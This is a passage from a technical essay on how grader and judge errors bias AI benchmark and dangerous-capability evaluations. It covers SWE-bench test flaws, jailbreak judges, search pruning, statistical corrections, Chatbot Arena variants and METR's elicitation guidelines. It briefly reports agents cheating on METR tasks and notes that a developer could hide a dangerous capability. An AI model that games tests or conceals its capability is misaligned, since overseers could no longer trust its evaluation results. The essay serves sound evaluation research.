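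Picking badly and pruning early lower the true quality of whatever the search delivers, but not necessarily the reported score, which comes from the same judge and may be inflated. If an evaluator then asks experts to check the delivered plan, their assessment will be accurate for that plan but will underestimate what the model can do.

### When more samples make up for a strict grader

Suppose a model solves each task in a suite on 10% of attempts, and the tests reject every wrong solution but accept only a fifth of the right ones. The effect of a longer search depends on how the accepted solutions are spread across the tasks.

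| Grader | Tasks passed, one attempt | Tasks passed, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every right solution | 10% | nearly 100% |
| Accepts a fifth of right solutions on every task | 2% | 87% |
| Accepts all right solutions on a fifth of tasks, none on the rest | 2% | 20% |

If some correct solutions pass on every task, the evaluator can recover most of the loss by drawing about five times as many samples. More samples don't help on a task where no correct solution can pass. The evaluator can't distinguish these cases from the average recall, which is 20% in both.

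### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified has the clearest examples of tasks whose graders reject almost every correct solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, in which at least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

| Flaw | Tasks |
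|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of implementation that the description leaves open | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description never mentions | 26 |
| Other problems | 7 |

OpenAI's summary counts all 82 tasks as having tests that reject correct solutions. The body of the post is less precise and attributes some of the problems to the task descriptions, so 75 is a safer count. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A correct fix that uses another name fails, and more samples help only if the model sometimes guesses the name.

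GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled release notes mentioning a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted. A model working only from the description can fail such a test even if it is able to fix the problem, while a model that saw the fix in training can pass.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. Tasks with impossible tests are bound to be overrepresented in such a group. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the same point. If none of the other 362 tasks had a flaw, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16%. The audit was also unlikely to find lenient tests, since tasks that models pass because of them would not have qualified.

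In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of the underlying software reviewed agents' patches from the same benchmark as they would any contribution. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject human patches that had been merged. They also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one task. With so few tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 19%, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit. The maintainers also applied a stricter standard than whether a patch fixed the bug, since many of their objections concerned code quality.

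False rejections are easy to overlook because they look like failures by a weak model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own grading code, found while building a benchmark on reviving old software. Of these, 24 rejected correct work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

Tests written by a language model can reject many more correct solutions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), nearly everything that these test suites accepted was correct, but they accepted only 4–44% of correct solutions. Throwing out every suite that rejected a known correct solution reduced false rejections to 5% or less.

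### Judges that miss harmful answers

Jailbreak studies mostly focus on judges that inflate attack success rates, but some judges greatly underestimate those rates. Gao compared four judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 responses from the HarmBench classifier's validation set. The annotators had labelled about 270 of them harmful, a true rate of 45%. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

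| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Qwen2.5-7B has the best precision in the table, but its reported rate would be less than a fifth of the true rate. Gao recommends multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision, but warns that this does not correct for low recall. Here it would lower the reported rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, slightly further from the true rate.

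Gao also surrounded harmful responses with harmless text, leaving the responses themselves unchanged. Each LLM judge then reversed more than half of its correct "harmful" verdicts, while the classifier reversed few. Many jailbreaks ask for an answer in an innocent-looking frame, so a judge with this weakness could miss the harmful answers those attacks obtain.

These numbers are weak evidence of how a leading model would perform as a judge. The three LLM judges were small open models, Gao did not tune their instructions, and two of the flip rates were calculated from only 16 and 47 responses. The classifier also had an advantage because its developers built the dataset to validate it. On another set of 1,040 responses, described in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), the same classifier missed 21 of 48 successes, a recall of 56%.

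### Choosing badly among good candidates

An evaluator who ranks outputs needs a judge that can pick the best of several answers to the *same* prompt. Evaluators usually check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset, but this correlation can be high even when the judge can't pick the best answer to a given prompt. Suppose a judge scores three laboratory plans for an easy problem and three for a hard one.

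| | True quality of the three plans | Judge's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 95, 90, 85 | 90, 90, 90 |
| Hard problem | 50, 40, 30 | 40, 40, 40 |

The correlation over all six plans is 0.97. The judge's scores correctly reflect that one problem is harder, which accounts for nearly all the variation. But the scores are useless for choosing a plan, because all plans for the same problem get the same score.

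Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared GPT-5's scores as a judge with reference scores for four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from a public chatbot site. The correlation was 0.47 overall and 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from its scores, which leaves only the differences between responses to the same prompt.

Landesberg then calculated how much of the possible gain the judge captured, where picking at random counts as 0% and always picking the best response counts as 100%. The judge captured 21%. It picked the best response 32% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. An evaluator using this judge for best-of-four would conclude that extra samples hardly help, even though the pool contained much better responses.

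Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge could give any mark from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave both responses the same mark in 67% of pairs. So Landesberg showed the judge both responses together and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%.

That improvement may not carry over to larger searches. The pairs included 500 in which one response was deliberately bad, which raises the figure. When Landesberg had judges compare all four responses to a prompt with one another, they did worse than with ordinary marks. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 26% to 12% of the possible gain, and GPT-5 fell from 80% to 69%. Those tests used only 100 and 40 prompts. Oddly, GPT-5's ordinary marks captured 80% in the small test and 21% in the main one, so the small test is weak evidence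 about the size of any effect.

A better judge helps more reliably. On a shared set of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and captured 69% of the possible gain, while Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and captured 19%. Evaluators can overestimate a judge by testing it on easy cases. Adding the deliberately bad responses to the main dataset raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 without making the judge any better at choosing among the decent responses.

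### Searches that discard the right path

Early pruning does the most damage in searches with many stages. If a search has ten stages and the grader has a 90% chance at each stage of keeping at least one candidate that could still succeed, the chance that any survives to the end is only about 35%.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared such a search with repeated sampling. Their program wrote eight possible next steps for every partial solution it was keeping, had a grader score them, and continued only from the highest-scoring ones. Repeated sampling wrote the same number of complete solutions without guidance. A problem counted as solved if any complete solution reached the right answer. The table shows the guided search's lead, in percentage points, for one type of grader on MATH benchmark problems.

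| Difficulty | One complete solution | 32 complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |

The grader's guidance helped when the search budget was small but hurt when it was large, most of all on the hard problems for which people use guided search. In 77–89% of failed searches, the program had written a partial solution that could still have led to the right answer, but discarded it because the grader ranked it too low.

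Much of this happens because there are so many dead ends. Suppose promising steps score two points higher than dead ends on average, and every score has random error with a standard deviation of 1. A promising step then scores below a single dead end 8% of the time, but below the highest-scoring of a hundred dead ends 68% of the time. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves a general version of this result for normal errors. The paper's remedy is to keep a varied set of high-scoring partial solutions instead of just the top few, which improved guided search by 17–35% on average without changing the grader.

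Yu and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters. Their comparison slightly overstates the benefit of repeated sampling, because an evaluator without an answer key would still have to find the right solution among the 32. Neither study pruned prompts or scaffolds. But an evaluator who tries 50 prompts on a few tasks each and keeps the best five is running the same kind of search, and a judge that gives short plans low scores would eliminate, in the first round, every prompt that produces them.

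### Why the two kinds of error need not cancel

*What Counts as Attack Success?* shows that a grader's total can mean very little even when its two kinds of error cancel. People labelled 48 of the paper's 1,040 responses as real successes, and eight automated evaluators judged the same responses. The results for four of those evaluators are below.

| Evaluator | Real successes missed | False successes added | Successes reported |
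|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 7 | 27 | 68 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 3 | 20 | 65 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 33 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 58 |

Of these four, OpenAI Moderation came closest to the true total of 48. Only 13 of the 58 responses it flagged were real successes.

Even the total comes out right only by coincidence. If a model's true success rate is p, and the grader has recall t and false positive rate f, measured success equals true success only when

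p = f / (f + 1 − t).

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, had an LLM judge check the test results on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests rejected right solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. At those rates, a model that truly succeeds 26% of the time would get an accurate score. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would score 15%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time would score 49%, so a real gap of 50 points would shrink to 34.

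At those rates, a perfect model would score 76%, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that the best score on the public tasks had already reached 80.3%, so the rates can't hold for every model. That later audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, some by tests that are too strict and others by tests that are too lenient, and OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark. The faults auditors find also depend on which tasks they examine. OpenAI began with tasks that an automated filter had flagged, partly from records of failed attempts. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 tasks drawn at random, in which the most common fault was leniency.

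False rejections and false passes that cancel out with one attempt per task can also stop cancelling when the model gets more attempts. Suppose a model always solves 40 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 60. The tests reject every correct solution on three of the 40, and accept 5% of wrong attempts on the 60. With one attempt per task, the model passes 37 tasks correctly and about three by mistake, so its total of 40 is accurate. With ten attempts per task, it passes about 61, because false passes rise to about 24 while the three solved tasks are still rejected.

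Making tests stricter tends to reduce the number of wrong programs they accept but increase the number of correct ones they reject. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, the developers of SWE-ABS, which strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the new tests depended on particular behaviour of the official fix. They revised or removed those tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had passed a weaker set of tests and failed a stronger one. As the researchers refined their rules for what counted as a real error, the share of programs judged wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%. The rest included correct code that the extra tests had rejected. Experiments that use stronger tests as the gold standard may therefore count some real successes as score inflation.

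### What a missed success costs when the question is danger

A score that is too low matters most when it measures a dangerous capability. OpenAI first cleaned up SWE-bench partly because it might use the benchmark under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* lists overly specific tests among the problems OpenAI had to fix.

Missed successes are also harder to catch than false ones, because experts usually check only the outputs that the grader has flagged as successes. One confirmed success shows that a model can do a task, but even 10,000 rejections don't show that it can't unless the grader would have recognised a success.

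A judge's errors can make a model look safer on one scale and more dangerous on another. For *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 transcripts for how well the model defended itself and 50 responses for how harmful they were. The main LLM judge's scores were 23.8 points higher than the experts' on defence and 18.4 points higher on harm. Averaging the two scales would hide much of this error. The errors on defence tended to be largest for the transcripts that the experts considered most unsafe.

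Understated scores matter more the closer a model is to a level that would change the decision. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reviewed many failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Dropping them raised the model's 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting its cheating as success raised the estimate to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.

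METR also called its review "a highly biased procedure", because it had looked only at failures. Rereading failed runs can uncover hidden successes and so raise the estimate, but it can't find a task that the model passed only because the scoring was lenient. METR later looked for faults in both directions when it overhauled its tasks, as described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

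## Estimating true success from labelled samples and held-out tasks

Repairing a whole suite of tasks, as METR did, takes a lot of expert time. It takes less time to leave the grader alone, have people label a sample of the outputs it scored, and use their labels to correct the reported success rate. This can fix errors in either direction, but only if the right outputs are labelled. Measuring how much of a winning score was luck still requires fresh tasks.

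### Two ways to correct a reported rate

The simplest correction is to multiply the reported success rate by the grader's precision, as Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both recommend. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends a method that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

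If a share θ of outputs are real successes, a grader with recall t and false positive rate f accepts a share

p = tθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

θ = (p − f) / (t − f).

The reported rate would be f if every output were a failure and t if every output were a success. The formula measures where the reported rate falls between these two values. It requires t to be larger than f, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, because otherwise the grader does no better than guessing.

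Suppose a study uses the HarmBench classifier and reports an attack success rate of 40%. The classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835 on Gao's sample of human-labelled responses. Gao doesn't give a false positive rate, but these figures imply about 52 false positives among 326 harmless responses, a rate of about 0.16. The Rogan-Gladen estimate of the true success rate is (0.40 − 0.16) / (0.974 − 0.16), or about 29%. Multiplying the reported rate by precision instead gives 33%.

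The results differ because precision depends on how common real successes are. In Gao's sample, 45% of responses were harmful. If only 29% are harmful, the classifier has more harmless responses to flag by mistake and fewer harmful ones to catch, so its precision falls to about 72%. Even multiplying by the right precision would give 28.7% instead of 29.5%, because this leaves out the real successes that the classifier missed.

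| Reported rate | Multiplied by precision | Rogan-Gladen estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 54% |
| 53% | 44% | 45% |
| 40% | 33% | 29% |
| 20% | 17% | 5% |
| 16% | 13% | 0% |

The two methods give nearly the same estimate when the classifier labels 53% of attacks successful, as it would on Gao's own sample. They disagree most when attacks rarely work. If a new defence stopped every attack, the classifier would still label 16% of them successful, and multiplying by precision would lower that figure by only three points.

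Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the judge's error rates stayed fixed. True success was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled sample. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. Methods that carried over the judge's precision, or the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels, from the labelled sample to the test data were biased whenever the two success rates differed.

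### Why the labels must come from the outputs the search selected

The Rogan-Gladen estimate allows for a change in how often the model succeeds, but it assumes that the grader's recall and false positive rate stay the same. Searching for high scores can change both. In the laboratory example, the judge accepted 10% of bad plans across all 50 prompts but 62% under the winning prompt. The judge accepted 70% of all plans from that prompt, but only 35% were good.

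| Source of the error rates | 70% multiplied by precision | Rogan-Gladen estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plans from all 50 prompts | 47% | 86% |
| Plans from the winning prompt | 30% | 35% |

With error rates from all the prompts, the Rogan-Gladen estimate raises the score from 70% to 86%, which is worse than no correction. If the judge really had accepted only 10% of bad plans and missed 20% of good ones, a prompt would have needed about 86% good plans to score 70%.

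Correcting a reported success rate with published error rates can also give a wrong estimate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, the HarmBench classifier caught 56% of real successes and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the other responses. Those rates would correct a reported 40% to 71%, whereas Gao's would correct it to 29%. On the paper's own responses, the classifier reported a success rate of 3.2%. Gao's rates would have corrected that to −16%, while human labels put it at 4.6%.

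An evaluator can avoid borrowed error rates by fixing the winning configuration, running it again, and labelling a random sample of the outputs the grader accepts and another of those it rejects. Then

true success = (share accepted × precision) + (share rejected × share of rejected outputs that are real successes).

For the winning prompt this is 0.70 × 6/14 + 0.30 × 1/6, or 35%. Multiplying the flagged share by precision gives only the first term. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* read only flagged responses, so their labels can't be used to estimate the second term.

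Labelling rejected outputs is tedious when nearly all of them are failures, but a panel of graders can reduce the work. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, eight automated graders unanimously rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and unanimously accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 real successes. An evaluator could label every disputed output and a small random sample of the unanimous ones, then weight each group by its size. The random sample is needed to find successes that every grader missed.

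Comparing two configurations is even more sensitive to the use of error rates measured elsewhere. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had an LLM judge grade two models' answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
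| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's recall exceeded its false positive rate by 0.38 on Qwen's answers but by only 0.09 on Gemma's. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by this difference, so a small difference magnifies any error in the estimates of the two rates. Using the same rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. The same problem could arise when comparing two prompts for one model if the judge marks one style of answer less accurately.

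PPI++ starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it for the difference between the judge's average over all outputs and its average over the labelled ones. It gives this adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan-Gladen. In the biology test, PPI++ was the only method in the table that correctly put Gemma ahead, though it exaggerated the lead. Fiedler advises making weaker claims when the judge is this poor, instead of looking for a formula that gives a better answer.

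### How many labels a correction needs

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of a Rogan-Gladen estimate. Its squared standard error is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²,

where n is the number of graded outputs, m₀ the number of labelled failures and m₁ the number of labelled successes. For a reported rate of 40% over 400 responses, a labelled sample as large as Gao's gives an estimate of 29% plus or minus 7 points. With 25 labelled failures and 25 labelled successes, the margin doubles to about 14 points.

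In this example, most of the uncertainty from the labels is about the false positive rate. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a labelling budget, evaluators would label nearly four failures for every success. They don't know which outputs are failures before labelling them, but they can label a small pilot sample, then draw more outputs from the group likely to contain the kind they need.

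With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled negatives for one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable when an estimate is slightly negative by chance, but a strongly negative one suggests that the error rates don't apply to these outputs, and setting it to zero hides this problem.

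The correction also fails when the grader reports no successes or no defects, because there is nothing to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an LLM judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

Estimating success directly from the labels is often more precise than using them to correct the grader. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods for an LLM judge, using a fixed number of labels and assuming that the judge could mark unlimited outputs. If the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, it must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to give the more precise estimate. For a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts, the threshold is 93%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

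An evaluator with a mediocre judge should consider having people label a random sample of the winning configuration's outputs and reporting the success rate they find. This estimate requires no assumptions about the judge. With 100 labels and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

### Correcting a rate that counts a task as solved if any attempt passes

All these formulas apply to single outputs. Using them on an "any of N" rate can give badly wrong results. Suppose a model never complies with harmful requests, so the true rate is zero, and an evaluator draws 20 responses to each request. If the classifier independently flags 16% of harmless responses, it will flag at least one response to 97% of the requests. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to that 97%, with the error rates for single responses, gives a corrected rate of 99%. Multiplying the 97% by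 precision instead gives 81%.

The error rates have to describe the same unit as the reported rate. *Catching One in Five* acknowledges a mismatch in its own example, where the judge's recall of about 0.2 was for types of defect but the reported rate counted conversation turns. The paper therefore treats the corrected figures as rough orders of magnitude.

An "any of N" rate counts tasks, so an evaluator can take a random sample of the tasks that the search marked as solved. People then check each task's accepted outputs until they find a real success or run out. The share of sampled tasks with a real success estimates the task-level precision. People can check the outputs from a sample of tasks marked as unsolved in the same way to estimate how many solved tasks the grader missed.

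This check works properly only if the search continues after its first accepted output, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends. Several accepted outputs per task also make it possible to see whether the grader's errors cluster. Suppose precision is 22% and people label two accepted outputs from each task.

| Labels on the two outputs | Errors independent | Errors identical within a task |
|---|---|---|
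| Both real | 5% of tasks | 22% |
| One real, one false | 34% | 0% |
| Both false | 61% | 78% |

If mixed pairs are common, checking more outputs per task will probably uncover more real successes. If they are rare, it is better for labellers to check more tasks.

### Separating luck from grader error

The winner's curse inflates the top score even when the grader is perfect. Suppose 20 scaffolds are equally good and each has a 50% chance of solving any task. On 50 tasks, each scaffold's score has a standard deviation of about 7 points. The highest of 20 such scores averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 63%, which is 13 points above its true success rate purely by luck.

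The gain from luck falls to about 4 points with 500 tasks. It is also smaller if scaffolds tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. In METR's tests of GPT-5, for example, only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon had mixed results. If a third of the 50 tasks here were uncertain, luck would add about 8 points.

Running the winning scaffold on fresh tasks removes this luck, because the new results had no part in choosing it. Fresh tasks also show whether the scaffold overfits the original tasks, which rerunning it on those tasks would not. But they don't remove grader error, as the null models' success on unseen AlpacaEval instructions showed. If the scaffold wins because the judge accepts 26% of its failures, it will score 63% on the fresh tasks too.

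To separate these causes, an evaluator needs a second measure on the fresh tasks, preferably human review.

| Why the winner scored 63% | Fresh tasks, same grader | Fresh tasks, human review |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | 50% | 50% |
| Grader error | 63% | 50% |
| Real improvement | 63% | 63% |

All three causes usually contribute. The drop from the original score to the fresh score estimates the combined effect of luck and overfitting to the tasks, and the further drop to the human score estimates grader error. Both estimates need plenty of data. With 50 fresh tasks, chance alone can move the score by 14 points in either direction, as much as the effect the evaluator is looking for. A second automated grader is cheaper than human review, but it will miss any errors it shares with the original grader.

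### Reusing held-out tasks

Evaluators reuse their test sets because new tasks take a lot of work to create. Looking at a test score does no harm if nobody acts on it, but an evaluator who changes a prompt because of its test score has made the test set part of the search.

The damage can build up much faster when someone uses the scores to combine submissions than when they pick the best of a fixed list. For example, suppose a guesser who knows none of the answers to a test of 50 yes-or-no questions submits 20 random answer sheets and sees their scores. The best sheet scores 63% on average. If the guesser instead reverses every sheet that scored below half and then takes a majority vote on each question, the combined sheet scores 69% on average. With 100 sheets, the best one averages 68% and the vote 87%. On new questions, all of these methods would average 50%.

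Daniel Russo and James Zou found a general limit on such gains. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), they bound the expected error by the mutual information between the data and the result of the analysis, which measures how much the data influenced the choice. If each score has a standard error of σ and the choice carries I nats of information about the scores, the expected overestimate is at most σ√(2I), provided the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. This limit has the same form as the one for best-of-N.

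Choosing one scaffold from 20 carries at most log 20, or 3.0 nats, of information. On 50 tasks, the bound is therefore 17 points, not far above the expected 13. Ten rounds of choosing between 20 revisions could carry 30 nats, which would raise the bound to 55 points, too loose to be useful. Real searches may overfit much less, but the bound can't guarantee that they will.

Limiting what the evaluator learns from each test reduces the problem. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder, designed for machine-learning competitions, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so entrants don't see small lucky gains and can't build on them.

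Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed a similar method, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares each configuration's score on the visible development data with its score on the hidden test data. If the two are close, it returns the development score, and the analyst learns almost nothing about the test data. If they are far apart, it returns the test score plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

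The method suits data sets much larger than most agent evaluations. Its guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one data point can change the answers. The privacy parameter is 2B/(σn) for a budget B, noise level σ and n test items, and smaller values give more protection. With a budget of 10, noise of 5 percentage points and 10,000 items, the parameter is 0.04. With only 50 items, it is 8, and a single task could change the odds of an answer by a factor of almost 3,000.

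*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes giving only a yes-or-no answer to each hypothesis. It notes that the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the number of test items. For an evaluation with a few dozen tasks, setting some aside and using them once is probably simpler. None of these methods corrects the grader, because they only help keep scores on old tasks in line with scores on new tasks graded the same way.

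### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public example of selecting the best of many noisy scores. Its users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many private versions of a model there and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

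Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the model developer Cohere, prove that the highest of several equally noisy ratings overestimates a typical one on average. The size of this effect in their simulation is less clear, because they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports results from submitting multiple entries to the live Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

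LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect, noting that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap. With margins of about 20 points, two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. This noise also supports the original argument, because a developer who publishes the higher of two such ratings gains about 6 points on average without having a better model.

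The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the stronger objection that the simulation draws ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose, and doesn't separate real differences between variants from noise in the votes. Picking a variant that users truly prefer is a legitimate use of a benchmark. When the operators simulated identical submissions using real voting data, the gain was about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

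The operators are probably right that luck adds little when every variant gets thousands of votes. Fresh votes after release should remove most of what remains. In May 2025, LMArena adopted a rule that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, its model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. By April 2026 the site, now named Arena, was marking any privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model had enough fresh votes. It still lets developers test several variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three.

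However, fresh votes come from the same kind of voters, so they can't correct for a model that has learned to please voters without getting better. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live site. That objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve a lot on one kind of test without improving much elsewhere.

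### METR's elicitation guidelines

METR's 2024 guidelines apply the same separation of tasks to dangerous-capability evaluations. Evaluators improve the model's prompts, training and scaffold on a development set, then measure the model's performance on a separate test set. METR's accompanying protocol suggests using its public tasks for development and its private ones for the test. It also recommends writing extra practice tasks so that the agent doesn't overfit the development set.

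The guidelines then ask evaluators to sort the remaining failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | What to do on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the development set |
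| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step and runs out of budget | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and accept what remains |

Evaluators can stop working on the development set once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing. They then read every test run that scored below the maximum and explain why it fell short.

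The main warning sign of overfitting is a development score well above the test score, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets. If evaluators suspect overfitting, the guidelines suggest that they also test an agent fitted less closely to the development tasks. An agent may be able to pass by guessing if it occasionally succeeds on very hard tasks or if its scores swing widely between runs, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10.

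The guidelines treat spurious successes more strictly than spurious failures. An evaluator who finds a suspicious success should change and rerun the task only if there is a clear bug in the agent or task code, or if a new human attempt shows that the task has become much easier. METR was concerned that a developer could hide a dangerous capability by dismissing inconvenient successes as spurious.

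This rule pushes scores upwards. Suppose the grader passes 40 of 100 test runs, six of them wrongly, and fails six others for spurious reasons, so that 40 runs should pass. If the evaluators fix all six spurious failures but can prove a clear bug in only two of the false passes, they will report 44. For a safety decision, that overestimate may be acceptable because it makes missing a danger less likely. The rule is bad for choosing between scaffolds, because it leaves most of a scaffold's doubtful passes in its score.

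The protocol also guards against lucky results that make a model look less capable than it is. A developer who must show that a model is below a danger threshold could keep repeating the tests until the 95% confidence interval falls below the threshold. If the model is exactly at the threshold, the chance of wrongly clearing it is 2.5% when the developer checks the data once, but about 10% when they check ten times. METR therefore requires a correction for stopping early.

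METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or tested whether the three kinds of failure are distinct in practice. METR also acknowledged that the process can overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat real failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they miss failures that would be easy to fix.

METR has since become stricter about successes and now scores cheating runs as failures by default. The guidelines also don't address a drawback of reading every failed test run. Evaluators learn what the test tasks require and may use that knowledge when they build the next scaffold, so the test set is no longer fresh for the next model.

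## Testing the grader with known failures and deliberate exploits

Human labels are expensive, and an evaluator needs new ones whenever the winning prompt or scaffold changes. Controls reduce this cost by testing the grader on cases where the evaluator already knows the right verdict. In a negative control, the evaluator runs the search on something that cannot succeed, so any success the grader records is an error. In a positive control, the evaluator submits work known to be good and counts how much the grader rejects.

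### Agents that do nothing

The simplest negative control is an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than an agent built on GPT-4o (35%). In some of these tasks, the customer requests something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent looks up the rules and refuses. The benchmark defines success on those tasks as leaving the environment unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

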